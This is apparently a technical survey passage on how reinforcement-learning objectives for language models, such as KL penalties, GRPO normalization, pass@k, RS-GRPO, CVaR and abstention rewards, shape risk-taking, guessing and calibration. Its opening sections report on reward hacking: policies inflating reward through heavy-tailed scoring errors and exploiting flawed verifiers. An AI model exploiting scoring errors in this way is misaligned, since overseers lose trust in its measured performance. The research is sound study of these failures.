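The penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

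For example, suppose the reference model gives an answer with a reward of at least 1,000 about once in a million attempts. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If rewards of a million occur once in a trillion attempts, producing them once in 100,000 attempts also adds 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015. At β = 0.04, both penalties are negligible. In the formula above, E_ref[exp(r/β)] is infinite for every β.

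If these extreme rewards come from scoring errors, the reward can rise without limit while the true quality of the answers stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that it doesn't happen at the optimum if the errors and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit; quality then also grows without limit as β approaches zero.

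This problem arises only if mean rewards are heavy-tailed across answers. An answer with a modest mean reward gets no extra weight for having a heavy-tailed payoff, because the policy can't change that answer's odds of a high payoff.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open-source reward models. They also searched for token strings with extreme rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. They warn that future reward sources could be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common in the real world.

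A bounded reward, such as pass/fail, rules out this failure but not ordinary exploitation of a flawed checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a limit on KL divergence keeps exploitation rare only if the limit is small and the reference policy rarely exploits the checker. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) adds that at every penalty weight β, the optimal policy favors whatever raises the reward, so increasing β shrinks the shortcut and the legitimate gains together.

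### Pass/fail rewards

With a pass/fail reward and a reliable checker, the optimum multiplies the probability of every right answer by exp(1/β) before rescaling, as follows from the closed form in *Beyond Normalization* (2026). The log-odds of passing therefore rise by exactly 1/β:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + 1/β,

where p_ref is the reference's success rate. At β = 1, a success rate of 20% rises to 40%. At β = 0.04 the odds grow by a factor of about 72 billion, so a model that starts with one success in a million attempts would eventually pass more than 99.99% of the time.

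Rad and colleagues show how training would reach this point. In their simplified model, the penalty pulls the log-odds back toward the reference at a speed of β times their distance from it. If the reward pushes the log-odds away at a constant speed of 1, the two balance at a distance of 1/β.

Mroueh works out what happens when GRPO's group normalization is added, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1, so the equation becomes

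ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + 1/(β√(p(1 − p))).

The success rate p now appears on both sides of the equation. A solution is called a fixed point because training that reaches it stays there. Every fixed point lies above the reference model's success rate. The square root is at most 0.5, so the log-odds rise by at least 2/β, which is twice the rise without normalization. At β = 1, a success rate of 20% rises to about 68%, compared with 40% without normalization.

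This example has a second, unstable fixed point at a success rate of about 93%. Above it, the rewards vary so little that normalization amplifies their differences enough to outweigh the KL penalty, and the success rate rises toward 100%.

Mroueh tested the theory by training a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1. At that setting, the log-odds of success should rise by at least 20, which implies near-perfect success on any problem the model already solves occasionally. After one pass through the training problems, the average success rate on test problems had risen from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates barely improved on problems the model had never solved, as the theory predicts. The gap between 37.5% and near-perfect success illustrates that real training often stops long before it reaches the optimum. A model may therefore keep much of the reference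 model's behavior even if the penalty is too weak to preserve it.

### Normalization with graded rewards

Without normalization, a KL-regularized model responds to the size of the difference between two mean rewards. Vojnovic and Yun show that when a prompt has two possible answers with fixed rewards, GRPO's normalization cancels this size, so only the order of the rewards matters. The same cancellation occurred for groups that share one draw.

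Their analysis uses GRPO's version of the penalty. Once training has settled, this penalty acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The swap makes little difference in the running example. With mean-centering alone, β = 0.04 and a reference that gambles 20% of the time, the trained model gambles 71% of the time under GRPO's penalty and 75% under the standard KL penalty.

GRPO's normalization makes a large difference. Suppose one answer always earns 0.5, the other always earns 0.4, and the reference model gives the better one 20% of the time. With β = 0.04, GRPO raises that share to 97% in groups of two and to 99.9% in very large groups. The results would be exactly the same if the better answer earned only 0.401, whereas mean-centering alone would then leave its share at about 20%.

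When one option is a gamble, groups of two follow the sign rule from the previous section, but the KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its reference policy. The gamble in the running example beats the sure 0.4 exactly half the time, so the model keeps its reference gambling rate of 20%. If the choice is instead between a 60% chance of 1 and a sure 0.7, the gambling rate rises from 20% to 85%, even though the gamble has a lower average reward.

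When groups are very large and each answer gets a separate draw, GRPO favors the option with the higher mean reward, but randomness in an answer's reward still affects how far the policy moves. Vojnovic and Yun describe normalization as changing the effective strength of the KL penalty from β to βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Their closed-form result for large groups computes σ from the mean rewards alone, which is correct only if each answer has a fixed reward. The next table instead uses the full variance, including the coin flip, in their general condition. In each row, the alternative to the option is a sure reward of 0.4, β is 0.04, and the reference policy chooses the option 20% of the time.

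| Option | Average | Mean-centering takes it | GRPO takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 99.9% |
| 50% chance of 1 | 0.5 | 71% | 86% |
| 1% chance of 50 | 0.5 | 71% | 39% |

Noise strengthens the pull of the reference, so GRPO takes the noisier options less often here and looks risk-averse. It looks risk-seeking when the reference takes the option 80% of the time and the sure amount is 0.6. GRPO then cuts the rate to 3% for the 50% chance of 1, but only to 66% for the 1% chance of 50. As with rare disasters, the result in the last row of the table would require far more than 64 answers per prompt.

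Together, a KL penalty and group normalization make a model sensitive to randomness in its environment, even in large groups, where normalization alone would make it favor the option with the higher average reward. A developer who wants a risk-neutral model can drop the division by the standard deviation and keep the penalty.

### How common KL penalties are in 2026

These effects depend on whether developers use the KL penalty, and not all do. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes it as a key part of training on human feedback, where the reward comes from a learned model. Its role in training with verifiable rewards is disputed, and some researchers argue for dropping it so that the model can explore more and training uses less memory.

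*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *ReasonXL* (2026) set the KL coefficient β to zero. *Copying Is Not Grounding* keeps it at 0.04, the value from *DeepSeekMath*. That value was also the default in the open-source training library TRL when Vojnovic and Yun wrote in 2025.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) phases out the KL penalty while training models to write database queries, lowering β from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. Compared with no penalty, this schedule improved a small model's accuracy by about 2%. It also slowed the loss of entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it.

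## Do risk-sensitive training objectives make language models take or avoid gambles?

Researchers have trained language models with both risk-seeking and risk-averse objectives, mostly on math problems and on scores for tone or toxicity. The training changed how varied the models' answers were and which prompts they handled well. But in these experiments the same answer always earns the same score, so the only gamble is the model's random choice of answer. We can't tell from these results whether the models would bet differently on a coin flip.

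### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. It suits coding and math, where a user can try several solutions and keep one that works. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k training therefore climbs

h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and its average update is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. An attempt makes a difference only if none of the others has solved the problem.

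Training for pass@4 gives a prompt with a 10% success rate 2.9 times the weight it would get under mean-centering, and a prompt with a 90% success rate 0.004 times. In the earlier example, long solutions raised the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 10% and lowered it on a moderate one from 57% to 50%. Pass@4 rises by 16 percentage points on the hard problem and falls by 3 on the moderate one, so training favors long solutions even though the average success rate drops. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a pass@k update can lower single-attempt accuracy while raising pass@k.

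Like GRPO, pass@k training never favors an answer that passes less often on a given prompt. It doesn't reward variety on that prompt either. Variety helps when the model can't tell prompts apart. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which method a problem needs. If it always uses A, it solves 60%, however many attempts it gets. If it picks a method at random for each attempt, it solves 50% with one attempt but 94% within four. Pass@4 training therefore favors the random mixture, which hedges against the model's uncertainty about which kind of problem it faces.

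Some versions of pass@k training produce very few updates. In a method from Yunhao Tang and co-workers, an answer's advantage is the amount by which the group's best reward would fall without it. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) notes that with pass/fail rewards, this gives an update only if exactly one answer in the group is right. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Walder and Karkhanis later extended pass@k to graded rewards by maximizing the average of the best reward among k attempts.

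### Exponential utility in the advantage

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used the exponential-utility objective, (1/λ) ln E[exp(λr)], with a positive λ. They apply it to each prompt separately, with the average running over the model's own answers, and then average over prompts. Their method, RS-GRPO, replaces the GRPO advantage with

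A_i = (1/λ) × [exp(λr_i) / mean(exp(λr₁), …, exp(λr_G)) − 1].

A risk-sensitive objective gives more weight to rare successes and less to rare failures than mean-centering alone does. If two answers in eight are right and λ = 2, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.92 and each wrong one −0.31, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 under mean-centering. If seven are right, the wrong answer gets −0.42 instead of −0.875.

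*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) gives a simplified form of the objective for pass/fail rewards, (1/λ) ln(1 + p(e^λ − 1)), where p is the success rate. With λ = 4, the objective equals 0.46 at a 10% success rate. The next table compares this objective with pass@4. The weight in the table is the slope of the objective with respect to p, which is always 1 under mean-centering.

| Success rate | Pass@4: value / weight | RS-GRPO, λ = 2: value / weight | RS-GRPO, λ = 4: value / weight |
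|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 / 3.9 | 0.03 / 3.0 | 0.11 / 8.7 |
| 10% | 0.34 / 2.9 | 0.25 / 1.9 | 0.46 / 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.94 / 0.5 | 0.72 / 0.8 | 0.83 / 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.00 / 0.004 | 0.95 / 0.5 | 0.97 / 0.3 |

Both objectives favor hard prompts, but RS-GRPO keeps training on easy ones, while pass@4 almost ignores them.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea on a bandit problem with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action paid 1.0, and a second peak paid 0.6. The policy started concentrated on the second peak. It stayed there when λ was below 4 and found the best action when λ was 4 or higher.

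Suppose a model chooses an action worth 1 with probability 1%, an action worth 0.6 with probability 90%, and an action worth 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.55, so the best action has an advantage of 0.45 and the middle one has an advantage of 0.05. But the model samples the middle action 90 times as often, so training raises its log-odds faster, and the best action loses probability. With a risk-sensitive objective at λ = 4, the advantages are 1.04 and 0.01, and the best action gains probability, though it still loses probability at λ = 2. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always produces an update that favors the best action, although raising λ further eventually slows learning.

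No action in this bandit is a gamble. Always taking the best action also maximizes expected reward, so the risk-neutral policy did not reach the optimum of its own objective. Here λ improves the search without changing which action is best.

On math problems, Jiang and colleagues used λ = 2 and averaged results over six benchmarks. These are three of the five models:

| Model | Before training: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
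|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

RS-GRPO clearly improved pass@32 and maintained or slightly improved single-attempt accuracy. Two dedicated pass@k methods scored higher on pass@32 with the 7-billion-parameter model, at 51.0% and 49.8%, but neither improved single-attempt accuracy over GRPO.

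That model also gave more distinct final answers after RS-GRPO than after GRPO. About 8% of problems went from never solved to solved up to 40% of the time, while 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, while 1% went from usually to always solved. These shifts are what one would expect from the weights in the table.

How much ordinary GRPO narrows a model's range depends on the setup. It cut the pass@32 of Llama-3.1-8B from 27.9% to 21.0% in these experiments, but in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it raised the pass@32 of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 63% to 69%.

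### Why one curve gets two opposite labels

RS-GRPO's objective is risk-seeking, yet its curve over success rates is concave, which usually means risk aversion. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) also describes this objective as both risk-seeking and concave in the policy. The two properties are compatible because the curve's height and its curvature concern different kinds of risk.

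With λ = 4, the objective is risk-seeking within a prompt because it assigns a value of 0.46 to a 10% chance of a reward of 1, far above the average reward of 0.1.

Because of the bend, a model scores higher when its success rate is even across prompts than when it is uneven with the same average. A model that solves each of two prompts half the time scores 0.83. A model that solves one 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time scores (0.46 + 0.97)/2, or 0.72.

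With pass/fail rewards, the two properties go together because the curve runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, and a concave curve between those points lies above the straight line. A negative λ reverses both. At λ = −4, the even model scores 0.17 and the uneven one 0.28, so an objective that is risk-averse within each prompt gives more weight to prompts the model already solves. To improve results on hard prompts, a designer can use an objective that is risk-seeking within each prompt, or one that is risk-averse over scores pooled from many prompts.

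### Training on the worst cases

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) groups math questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by its number of right answers. The objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundle scores, normal weight to the middle 60% and none to the top 20%. A bundle can score badly because its questions are hard or because the model sampled poor answers, so the worst 20% reflects both variation across prompts and variation in the model's own sampling.

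Suppose the cutoffs for the bottom and top fifths are scores of 1 and 4. A bundle with four or five right answers gets an advantage of 0, a bundle with two gets −2, and a bundle with none gets −4 or lower. All answers in a bundle share its advantage, so training discourages the right answers in a low-scoring bundle along with the wrong ones. Right answers get higher advantages than wrong ones only on average, because they tend to be in better bundles.

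With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six hard benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO. Some of these gaps come from very few problems. On the 30-problem 2024 AIME competition, RiskPO's score corresponds to ten right answers and DAPO's to eight. RiskPO also kept the entropy of the model's answers higher throughout training.

Ren and colleagues also trained a version they call risk-seeking, which gives extra weight to the top 20% of bundles. Its entropy fell sharply, and its accuracy on a standard math test rose only from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. RS-GRPO's risk-seeking objective preserved variety, but it favors the best answers to each question rather than the best bundles. The best bundles contain mostly easy questions, while the best answers to a hard question are rare successes. RiskPO's "risk-averse" objective and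 RS-GRPO's "risk-seeking" one therefore both shift weight toward hard prompts.

The first work to apply CVaR to language models aimed instead to prevent rare toxic outputs. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) had the model complete one text per prompt and trained it on the lowest-scoring completions in each batch. Following Greenberg and colleagues, they started with whole batches and gradually narrowed to those completions. Since every batch contains many prompts, the lowest scores come partly from hostile prompts and partly from the model's sampling.

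In one task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. For the most negative openings, its average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after CVaR training. The last two scores had standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5 over three runs, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. On a test with toxic comments, where higher scores are better, CVaR training scored 2.06 and ordinary training scored 1.69, and the CVaR results varied much less between runs.

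Chaudhary and colleagues measured average performance on difficult prompts rather than the worst answers to a given prompt. Their model also did better than the ordinary one across all prompts, so, as with the cautious Atari agents, the results are no evidence that it trades average reward for safety.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to each prompt separately, so the tail consists of the model's worst answers to that prompt. The user sets the tail fraction τ when using the model, and extra parameters, about 1% of the total, adjust the model to it. During training, a second network predicts the cutoff between bad and acceptable answers for each prompt and τ.

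In the main experiments, the adjustable 70-million-parameter model averaged 8.54 on the worst 20% of its answers in a harm-avoidance test, where higher scores are safer. Separate models trained for that exact risk level scored 8.58. An untrained model that received the risk level only as text in its prompt scored 0.98.

The comparison models were each trained at one fixed τ. On film reviews, the model trained at τ = 0.1 scored 0.66 on its worst 20% of answers and 0.79 on its worst 80%, while the model trained at τ = 0.9 scored 0.29 and 0.89. The τ = 0.1 model apparently gave up some typical quality to avoid bad answers, as a model averse to risk in its own sampling should. But scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, and only the difference on the worst 20% is larger than that, so the loss of typical quality may be noise.

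### When the payoff itself is random

If each answer to a prompt has a fixed reward, a model that always gives the best answer faces no risk, so this policy is optimal for that prompt under both risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives. The objectives can still produce different models if improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, if a KL penalty keeps the model close to its reference policy, or if training stops early. When the reward for an answer is random, the optimal policy itself can depend on the objective.

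*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives an example of how much the source of randomness matters. A model judged whether programs were correct and could support a verdict of "buggy" with a counterexample. In some runs a checker tested the counterexample, and in others the reward was a lottery that initially had the same expected payoff. The two kinds of run could end with opposite behavior. Exploration can raise a model's odds with a checker but not with a lottery, and the counterexamples became valid more often only under the checker.

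No published result covers RS-GRPO with random payoffs, but its formula gives clear predictions. If the bandit's best action instead paid 1 with a 20% chance and 0 otherwise, its average payoff would be 0.2, but its value under the objective with λ = 4 would be 0.62, slightly more than the sure 0.6. RS-GRPO would therefore train the model to take the gamble over a sure amount three times its average payoff, provided each sampled answer gets its own draw.

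The prediction changes if all answers in a group share one draw. RS-GRPO then computes its certainty equivalent within each group, after the draw is settled, and averages over draws afterward. In the running choice between a sure 0.4 and a 50% chance of 1, always gambling is worth 0.5 for any λ. With λ = 4 and very large groups, the best policy gambles 58% of the time and is worth 0.56, because some answers in each group do well whichever way the draw goes. The model therefore learns to hedge, as it did with methods A and B.

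Setting λ = −4 to make a model cautious doesn't work when the draw is shared. Mixing gambles with safe choices then only lowers the score, so the best policy is to gamble every time, as a risk-neutral agent would. The same happens if the designer applies CVaR to each prompt separately. RiskPO and the method of Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by pooling scores from prompts with different draws, so unlucky draws end up in the worst tail. But hard prompts end up there too, and the objective can't separate them from unlucky draws.

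Outside language models, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* tested agents on landing a simulated spacecraft, where landing on the right side added a random bonus with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. An agent that maximizes its average reward over the worst 20% of cases should land on the left. Only the method introduced in the paper led agents to land there nearly every time. Training with a risk-averse objective may therefore fail to produce a risk-averse agent.

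### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for a language model trained with a risk-sensitive reinforcement learning objective. Two studies come close, but their models learn from a source that already reflects the desired risk attitude, not from the results of their own bets. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* measures choices between gambles and trains its models to imitate a copy of themselves that has a written description of the desired character. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trains models on choices labeled with a utility function.

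A direct test could adapt the earlier experiment on group normalization. The experimenter would train copies of one model with λ = −4, 0 and 4, without group normalization or a KL penalty. Each prompt would offer a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and the reward would be the payoff. The groups should be large because, according to *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, putting a small group's own average into this formula doesn't guarantee an unbiased update.

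With a separate draw for each answer, the three models should value a 50% chance of winning 1 at about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83, respectively. With shared draws, the first two should switch from the gamble to the sure amount when the sure amount reaches 0.50. The third should switch gradually, choosing the gamble about 89% of the time when the sure amount is 0.2 and about 11% of the time when it is 0.8.

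The experimenter would again need to vary the sure amount, because a model with more varied answers will gamble more often when it should refuse and less often when it should accept. On a single question, this could look like a change in risk attitude, but it doesn't change the sure amount at which the model gambles half the time.

Larger stakes would distinguish exponential utility from a proportional discount. Under exponential utility with λ = −4, a 50% chance of 10 is still worth only about 0.17, whereas under a proportional discount it would be worth about 1.7.

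A second comparison may be more useful for developers who already use these objectives on math. They could give the same questions to models trained with GRPO and models trained with RS-GRPO, both on pass/fail problems alone. Pass/fail rewards favor neither taking nor avoiding gambles, so any consistent gap would have to come from how the training generalizes. Each method would need several training runs, because two models can differ in their risk attitudes by chance.

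## How pass marks and scoring of wrong answers shape risk-taking

When an agent's reward is pass or fail, whether it passes often depends on a finer-grained quantity, such as a test score or a sum of money. The rule that turns this quantity into a pass or a fail determines how the agent gambles with it, although a pass/fail reward can't determine how the agent treats gambles in the reward itself.

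### A pass mark acts as a utility function

Suppose the outcomes in the running example are test scores. The safe option always scores 0.4, the gamble scores 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its score reaches a pass mark.

If the pass mark is 0.6, the safe option always fails and the gamble passes half the time, so the agent gambles. It would even accept a 1% chance of scoring 1. If the pass mark is 0.4, the safe option always passes, and the agent would refuse even a 99% chance of scoring 1.

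In both cases, the agent maximizes expected utility, where a score has utility 0 below the pass mark and 1 at or above it. This step function is neither concave nor convex, so we can't call the agent risk-averse or risk-seeking in general. It gambles when the safe option would score below the pass mark, and otherwise takes the safe option.

The same thing can happen when a developer gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A careful repair that always passes 95% of the tests earns nothing. A complete rewrite that passes every test 10% of the time and otherwise passes none earns 0.1 on average, so training favors the rewrite.

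### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how a gambler should bet to reach a target. Suppose the gambler has $25, needs $100, and can stake any amount on even-money bets that win with probability 0.4. Under bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Two wins turn $25 into $50 and then $100, so bold play succeeds 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better when the odds are unfavorable.

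The opposite strategy is to bet $1 at a time. LibreTexts' *Timid Play* describes the gambler's money as a random walk that moves up or down by $1 until it reaches zero or the target. The chance of reaching $100 first is

(1.5²⁵ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰⁰ − 1),

where 1.5 is the ratio of the chance of losing to the chance of winning. This is about 6 in 100 trillion. Every dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, and small bets give these losses time to add up.

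| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play reaches $100 | $1 bets reach $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 99.996% |

When the odds are favorable, small bets are far better. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* similarly finds that when two gamblers play against each other, in equilibrium the player with unfavorable odds plays boldly and the other plays timidly. A reward for reaching a target can therefore produce bold or timid play, depending on the odds.

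Bold play at unfavorable odds leaves the gambler with $16 on average, $9 less than at the start, so an agent rewarded in dollars wouldn't bet at all.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports something like bold play in a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model had 12 turns to play Minesweeper, in which the player uncovers the safe squares of a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. When the model was rewarded only for clearing the board, it hit mines much more often in the second half of the game. By then, a risky move might still win the game, and playing safe earned nothing if the board was left unfinished.

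Another version of the model was trained with a reward of half a win for surviving with an unfinished board. It hit a mine in 6.0% of games, compared with 17.0% for the first version, and its risk stayed much lower near the end of the game. It also cleared more boards (77.4% against 67.4%), so the first version could have done better even under its own scoring, and some of its late errors may have been poor play rather than deliberate gambles.

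### Choosing a risk attitude with random pass marks

A fixed pass mark gives an agent a crude utility function, but an experimenter can choose a smoother one. In *Controlling Preferences for Lotteries on Units of Experimental Exchange*, Berg, Daley and colleagues (1986) introduced the version of the lottery-ticket procedure that uses a curve to convert points into chances of winning. If x points give a chance u(x) of winning the prize, where u is any increasing function with values between 0 and 1, the overall chance of winning is the average of u(x). Anyone who wants the prize should therefore treat points as if u were their utility function.

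In training, the program could draw a random pass mark for each answer. The next table shows three such rules applied to the running choice, with v drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Pass mark | Chance that a score of x passes | Sure 0.4 passes | Gamble passes | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | x | 40% | 50% | gamble |
| v² | √x | 63% | 50% | sure 0.4 |
| √v | x² | 16% | 50% | gamble |

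The first rule makes the agent risk-neutral in the score, the second risk-averse and the third risk-seeking. All three use only pass/fail rewards.

Random pass marks would also avoid a problem with GRPO. When the choice is between a sure 0.3 and a 40% chance of 1, GRPO with groups of four favors the sure amount, even though the gamble has the higher average. Suppose the reward is pass/fail, and each answer gets a new pass mark drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and a new draw of the gamble. The sure amount then passes 30% of the time and the gamble 40%, so GRPO favors the gamble at any group size, as a risk-neutral rule should. The disadvantage is that training would be noisier, because a single pass or fail carries less information than a score.

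The method has worked well in some tests with people. Berg, Daley and colleagues reported support for it in two kinds of choice task. According to the later review by Berg and colleagues, people given a risk-seeking curve nearly always chose the riskier gamble, and people given a risk-averse curve chose the safer one. When people put prices on gambles, the effect was weaker for gambles with little variance, where risk attitude makes little difference to the price.

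These results look better than those from Heidelberg, where most people failed to act risk-neutrally when paid in lottery tickets. It may be easier to push people clearly toward caution or boldness than to make them exactly neutral. The method also assumes that people combine the gamble over points and the prize draw into a single chance of winning. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, found no violations of this assumption when each person made only one choice.

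### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this binary grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used it.

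Guessing here is no sign of risk-seeking, since a guess never scores less than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

on average. This is positive only when q is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

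Multiplying these scores by 1 − t and adding t doesn't change any choice. A right answer is then worth 1, "I don't know" is worth t, and a wrong answer is worth 0. With t = 0.4, this is the earlier choice between attempting a problem and taking a sure 0.4, where a risk-averse model needs higher confidence to attempt the problem than a risk-neutral one. But a model that abstains often may instead be risk-neutral and face a high penalty for wrong answers.

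### Training models to report their confidence

A developer can also reward a model for stating how confident it is and leave the decision about using the answer to someone else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the reward

correct − (stated confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports p, its average reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

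This wouldn't work with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0.

Ordinary pass/fail training left a calibration error of 0.37 on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Adding the confidence term cut this error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On math problems, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

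The benefit partly carried over to six other sets of questions. The untrained model's calibration error on these was 0.40. Pass/fail training raised it to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward used by Damani and colleagues can be derived from random confidence targets. Suppose the program draws a target t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers if its stated confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. The reward equals twice the average of this score over all targets. By stating a single confidence, the model therefore decides whether to answer at every possible penalty.

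### Training models to abstain

The main aim of He and colleagues was to train one model to follow whatever target the user puts in the prompt. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the t/(1 − t) penalty with GRPO, but the model behaved almost identically at every target.

They trace much of this failure to group normalization. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. In a group containing only wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, for example, the advantages are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 or 9.

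*Honesty Is a Race* summarizes a related effect, which Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. When few of the samples in a group attempt an answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation in effect replaces any penalty for wrong answers with a penalty of 1. For example, if one sample answers and seven abstain, the answer gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong. Training then favors answering whenever the model is more likely right than wrong, even if the developer set the penalty so that the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

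He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. Since very large penalties could then dominate training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model again abstained about equally often at every target. But removing the division wasn't enough by itself, because the model also failed to distinguish targets when they scaled the rewards down fully from the start.

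An accuracy of 81% is below a 90% target. The gap was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of such facts, even a 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. The model was presumably overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would have abstained more.

Rewards for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. Arora and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the goal was always reachable. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, c for going to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for failing. With c = 0.4, agents trained with GRPO or RLOO soon went to the safe square every time. At first they reached the goal so rarely that trying for it gave a lower average reward than the safe square, and once they stopped trying, they no longer learned how to get there. As with the hot stove effect, the result looks like caution,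 although an agent that could solve the maze would get a higher reward by doing so.

Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error)).

Suppose an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q. To maximize this objective, the model should always attempt the problem if q is at least c, and otherwise attempt it with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the model attempts the problem 22% of the time, which lets it keep learning, while an agent maximizing its average reward would never attempt it.

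Arora and colleagues trained a single model to follow five levels of caution, using instructions such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Compared with the instruction to always answer, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers on AIME competition problems from 79.1% to 8.9%, and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. But at most two thirds of the remaining answers were right, although answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. One would expect this from an objective that keeps some unpromising attempts.

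The behavior extended beyond math. On a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions about subjects such as history and medicine, the score for abstaining on the right questions rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8.

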